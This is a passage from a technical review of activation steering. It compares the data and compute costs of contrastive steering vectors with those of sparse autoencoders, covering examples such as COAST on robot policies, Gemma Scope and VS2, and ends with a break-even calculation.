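Several features of the tests probably make the gains look larger than a user should expect. On MetaWorld and LIBERO, the researchers used partly trained models because fully trained ones rarely fail. They chose the baselines' strengths on the same episodes they used for scoring. They give conflicting descriptions of how they chose COAST's settings, and COAST had more settings to try. The paper reports 30 test episodes per task, but nearly all the π0.5 success rates with and without steering are multiples of 1/15, which suggests 15 episodes. One episode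 would then change a task's success rate by almost seven percentage points.

When Miao and colleagues applied the same amounts of shrinking along random directions, success fell slightly below the unsteered level, which supports the choice of directions. COAST also raised π0.5's success rate by an average of 40 percentage points on three tasks with a real robot arm, including opening a drawer and closing a microwave. Each task had 15 trials, and the researchers did not test the SAE or mean-difference baselines on the robot.

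Failures on one task can sometimes serve as negative examples for another. For π0.5 on RoboCasa, a conceptor fitted to setting up a coffee mug raised success at opening a stand mixer by 54 points, compared with 13 points for the mixer's own conceptor. This case was selected as the best of many combinations, so it overstates the typical benefit. Across all pairs of tasks, a conceptor from another task helped more when the two tasks' failures varied along similar directions (a correlation of 0.30 on LIBERO and 0.49 on RoboCasa). Similarity between the tasks' successes did not predict whether it would help.

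## What each method costs in data and computation

When two methods steer about equally well, the choice may depend on how much data and computation each needs. These go into collecting examples, training, finding a good direction or feature, and running the steered model. Contrastive vectors need new examples for every concept but almost no training. An SAE takes a lot of computation to train, but it supplies directions for many concepts.

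### How many pairs a contrastive vector needs

Braun tested how quickly a difference-in-means vector stabilises as pairs are added. For each behaviour, Braun computed a reference vector from 500 pairs and compared it with vectors from random subsets of those pairs. For most behaviours, the cosine similarity was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. Drawing the subsets from the reference pairs probably raised these similarities slightly.

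A rough formula gives similar numbers. Suppose the differences between paired activations scatter independently around the true vector, and a typical difference is R times as long as that vector. The average of n differences then has a cosine similarity with the true vector of about

1 / √(1 + (R² − 1)/n)

In Braun's data, R was about 2 for the most steerable behaviours and above 4 for the least steerable. The formula gives:

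| Pairs | R = 2 | R = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| 150 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Ten pairs may be enough for an easy behaviour, while a hard one needs 100 or more. In both cases, a vector from a single pair is mostly noise, which fits Turner and colleagues' finding that such vectors are unreliable.

Two other studies measured how the steering effect changed with the amount of data. *VSPO* (2026), which uses steering vectors to guide reinforcement learning, reports that a score for how expert the model's replies sounded rose quickly over the first 100 to 150 pairs and then levelled off. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) varied the number of examples for a vegan persona and tried steering strengths from 1 to 10. Vectors from few examples worked best at low strengths, while vectors from more examples kept improving as the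 strength rose.

Noise would explain this result. With R = 4, a vector from ten pairs is about 58 per cent longer than the true one, and noise accounts for all the extra length. Raising the steering strength amplifies that noise along with the signal. In the study, the average difference between positive and negative examples also shrank as the number of examples grew, even though steering improved.

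Methods that learn a vector by gradient descent also need little data. Wu and colleagues trained ReFT-r1 on between 6 and 144 examples for each of ten concepts. At the earlier layers, its scores rose with more data and then leveled off.

A stable vector can still be a poor one. Braun's vectors often backfired, although 250 pairs are more than enough for stability.

### The price of examples

Language models can write the examples very cheaply. Each one in AxBench cost less than $0.00006, about the price of 100 tokens of output from GPT-4o-mini. Wu and colleagues put the cost of the 144 examples for one concept at about $0.008. At that price, examples for 16,000 concepts, the number of features in the smallest widely used SAEs, would cost about $130.

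Leaving out the negative examples would have saved almost no work, because all the concepts shared one set. Existing test questions can also supply negative examples with little extra work. For commonsense reasoning, *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* makes a positive example by joining a question to its correct answer, and a negative one by joining it to a randomly chosen wrong answer. Non-contrastive steering therefore saves meaningful work on examples only where suitable negatives are hard to define or need expert labelling.

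Wu and colleagues also steered towards new concepts without new examples. They trained a model to turn a written description of a concept into a steering vector, using ReFT-r1 vectors for about 16,000 other concepts as training data. On Gemma 2 2B, its vectors scored 18 per cent lower than ReFT-r1 vectors trained on examples, and on the 9B model they scored 26 per cent lower. In another test, they converted vectors from one model to the other with a learned linear map, which lowered the scores by 13 to 14 per cent. A user could therefore compute vectors on a small model and reuse them on a larger one, but training the map requires many vectors for the same concepts in both models.

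Turning examples into a difference-in-means vector takes very little computation. A language model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a 9-billion-parameter model performs about 18 billion operations per token. If the 144 examples average 150 tokens each, processing them takes about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations. Eight of the TPUv3 chips that Google used to train its SAEs could do this in about a second.

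### Training sparse autoencoders

The largest public collections of SAEs come from Google DeepMind. For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, or more than 2,000 counting versions with different levels of sparsity, each on 4 to 16 billion tokens. The whole project used over 20 per cent as much computation as training GPT-3. Google DeepMind (2024) puts this at about 15 per cent of the computation used to train Gemma 2 9B.

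*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models and includes related networks that trace computations across layers. Google DeepMind (2025) says the project stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters.

The SAE that Chatzoudis and colleagues trained for VS2 is tiny by comparison:

| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 | VS2 on CLIP ViT-B/32 |
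|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 2: 2B, 9B and parts of 27B | Gemma 3: 270M to 27B | One image encoder |
| Features per SAE | 16,000 to 1 million | 16,000 to 1 million | 3,072 |
| Total parameters | Hundreds of billions | Over 1 trillion | 4.72 million |
| Stored data | About 22 petabytes | About 110 petabytes | About 150 megabytes |

The last figure is an estimate for the activations of CIFAR-100's 50,000 training images, at 768 numbers per image and four bytes per number.

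The totals for Google's collections overstate what one user needs, because steering at a single layer takes only one SAE. For an SAE with 131,000 features on Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues could process a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds on eight TPUv3 chips. At that speed, training on 8 billion tokens takes about 1.95 million batches and 24.4 hours, or about 195 chip-hours.

Producing the activations takes more computation than training the SAE on them. For a layer halfway through the model, each token needs about 9 billion operations, so 8 billion tokens need about 7 × 10¹⁹. At the speed of the SAE training, this would take another 310 chip-hours. Storing the activations for that one layer takes about 100 tebibytes. Lieberum and colleagues calculate that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is usually at least ten times cheaper than generating them again. The saving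 matters to anyone who trains several SAEs on the same layer, but someone who knows the right settings in advance can train on activations as the model produces them, without storing them.

SAEs can be trained on much less data. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with 50 million tokens, 80 to 320 times fewer than Gemma Scope used. It first computed statistics on 500 million tokens to rescale the activations, so the model had to process more text than the SAEs were trained on. The paper evaluated the SAEs partly by how well their features could classify text, which is weak evidence about steering.

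For VS2, Chatzoudis and colleagues report the following training costs per image, in billions of operations (GFLOPs):

| | GFLOPs per image | Trainable parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, stored activations | 0.014 | 4.72 million |
| SAE, including CLIP's computation | 8.744 | 4.72 million |
| LoRA | 26.365 | 0.59 million |
| Full fine-tuning | 26.188 | 87.46 million |

For a single pass through the data, LoRA takes only about three times as much computation as training the SAE, because CLIP must first process every image to produce the SAE's activations. Those activations can be stored and reused, so over 100 passes the total per image is about 10 GFLOPs for the SAE and 2,600 for LoRA, or roughly 260 times as much. LoRA cannot reuse stored activations because it changes the encoder that produces them. Leaving out the computation CLIP uses to produce the activations makes the ratio appear to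 be nearly 1,900.

VS2's SAEs take little computation to train, but they can't always be reused on other datasets. Chatzoudis and colleagues trained one SAE on images from three datasets and applied it to others. On photographs of aircraft, this shared SAE lowered accuracy by 6.3 points, whereas an SAE trained on unlabelled aircraft images raised it by 2.8. A user with several kinds of image may therefore need to train an SAE for each, which is practical because the SAEs are small.

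### Finding the feature and the strength

Using a public SAE avoids the need to train one, but a feature must still be chosen. Searching published labels takes no examples and almost no computation, but AxBench showed that features chosen this way often steer badly. When AxBench instead selected features with examples, it used the same 144 per concept as for difference-in-means, so the SAE saved no data.

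Jørgensen and Hansen used existing Stack Exchange tags instead of paying for labels. For a private or unusual concept, someone would have to label the 50 or more positive posts their method needs, along with posts that lack the concept.

Trying features directly needs no labels but takes computation. Joseph and colleagues tested only about a quarter of the features in their CLIP SAE because they had limited computing power. For language models, Arad and colleagues' output score takes less computation because it needs only one short prompt per feature. Scoring all 131,000 features of an SAE on a 9-billion-parameter model would take about 10¹⁶ operations, less than a thousandth of what training the SAE takes. This identifies features that affect the output, but the user must still work out which one fits the goal.

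Every method also requires a search for a good steering strength, which can cost more than the training examples. In AxBench, tuning the strength took 70 replies per concept, and GPT-4o-mini gave each reply three ratings. If each rating takes 500 input tokens, the judging costs about 1.6 cents per concept, twice as much as the training examples. Jørgensen and Hansen's search took 400 replies per feature, or 20,000 per forum. For most forums, their whole procedure took less than 24 hours on one server with H100 chips.

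*Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) aims to shorten this search for contrastive vectors by using the geometry of the training activations, including how well the positive and negative examples separate along the steering direction. Building the vector already produces these activations, so measuring their geometry adds little computation.

### Running the steered model

Adding a fixed vector takes one addition for each number in the activation. For Gemma 2 9B, that is 3,584 additions per token, compared with about 18 billion operations for the model itself. A difference-in-means vector requires the same computation as an SAE feature's decoder direction, because the user no longer needs the SAE after copying the direction from it.

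Clamping takes more computation because the size of the edit depends on the feature's current level. An SAE with 131,000 features on this model has about 940 million parameters. Running its encoder and decoder in full takes about 1.9 billion operations per token, which adds roughly 10 per cent to the model's computation. Decoding only the active features reduces this to about 5 per cent. The SAE also takes up about 1.9 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter.

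The SAE's share of the computation can be much larger for a small model with a large dictionary. Gemma 2 2B has about 2.6 billion parameters, while its largest Gemma Scope SAEs have about 4.8 billion. Running one of them in full would take almost twice as much computation as running the model.

Most of this work is unnecessary when a user clamps a single feature, because the edit requires only that feature's level. With ReLU or JumpReLU, the level depends only on the feature's own encoder weights, offset and threshold. Computing the level and making the edit takes about 14,000 operations per token, less than a millionth of the model's total. Wu and colleagues point out that this shortcut doesn't work for top-k SAEs. Whether a feature is among the k most active depends on all the others, so the whole encoder has to run.

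VS2 also needs the whole encoder, but its SAE is so small that it increases the computation for encoding an image by only about 0.05 per cent, from 8.7295 to 8.7342 GFLOPs. Methods that adapt CLIP to each image by gradient descent need far more. Chatzoudis and colleagues estimate that one of them, test-time prompt tuning, needs 16.6 times as much computation as plain CLIP, because it processes 63 altered copies of the image in each of four optimisation steps.

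### When training an SAE pays off

Suppose a user wants to steer a 9-billion-parameter model towards many concepts and must decide whether to train an SAE. Let F be the cost of training it, E the cost of the examples for one contrastive vector, and L the cost of the labelled examples needed to choose one feature. Let s be the share of concepts for which the SAE has a usable feature. For the rest, the user builds a contrastive vector and reuses the labelled examples. The average saving per concept is s(E − L), so the SAE pays off after

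N = F / [s(E − L)]

concepts. The costs of tuning the strength and running the model are about the same for both methods if the user adds the feature's decoder direction, so they drop out.

Producing the activations and training the SAE takes about 500 chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, F is $1,000. For examples written by people, assume a price of 50 cents each and 150 pairs per contrastive vector, so that E is $150. Choosing a feature with 100 labelled examples then costs $50. If every concept has a usable feature (s = 1), the results are:

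| Source of examples | How the user chooses features | E | L | Concepts needed to pay off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Published or automatic labels | $0.008 | $0 | 125,000 |
| Language model | The same 144 examples | $0.008 | $0.008 | Never |
| People | Published or automatic labels | $150 | $0 | 7 |
| People | 100 labelled examples | $150 | $50 | 10 |

When a language model writes the examples, the SAE takes fewer resources than contrastive vectors only after 125,000 concepts, nearly as many as it has features. The threshold drops to ten or fewer if people write the examples. These numbers double if only half the concepts have a usable feature. The calculation leaves out the work of automatically labelling a new SAE's features and of tuning features that turn out not to work. Counting that work would favour contrastive vectors.

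Shortening the training run changes the result more than any of these details. Training on 50 million tokens and computing the statistics on 500 million would take about 21 chip-hours on this model, or roughly $40. The SAE would then recover its cost after about 5,000 concepts if a language model writes the examples, and after the first concept if people write them. This assumes that the SAE's features steer as well as those from a full run, which nobody has shown.

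With a ready-made public SAE, F is zero, so the user saves money from the first concept whenever choosing a feature costs less than building a contrastive vector. But if a language model generates the contrastive examples, the saving is under a cent per concept, which is less than the cost of tuning the strength. The user also needs a public SAE for the right model and layer. Gemma Scope covers every layer of the base Gemma 2 9B, but only three layers of the instruction-tuned version. For Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues made the SAEs for the instruction-tuned models by training existing SAEs further on chat data, which they found faster than training from scratch. A user with a modified version of a public model could do the same.

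Training an SAE to save money on examples therefore makes sense only when examples are expensive and the user has several concepts to steer. An SAE can also reveal concepts that nobody thought to list, whereas contrastive methods require the user to name each concept first. But Wu and colleagues note that a user can add a new contrastive vector at any time, while steering a concept missing from an SAE may require training another SAE.
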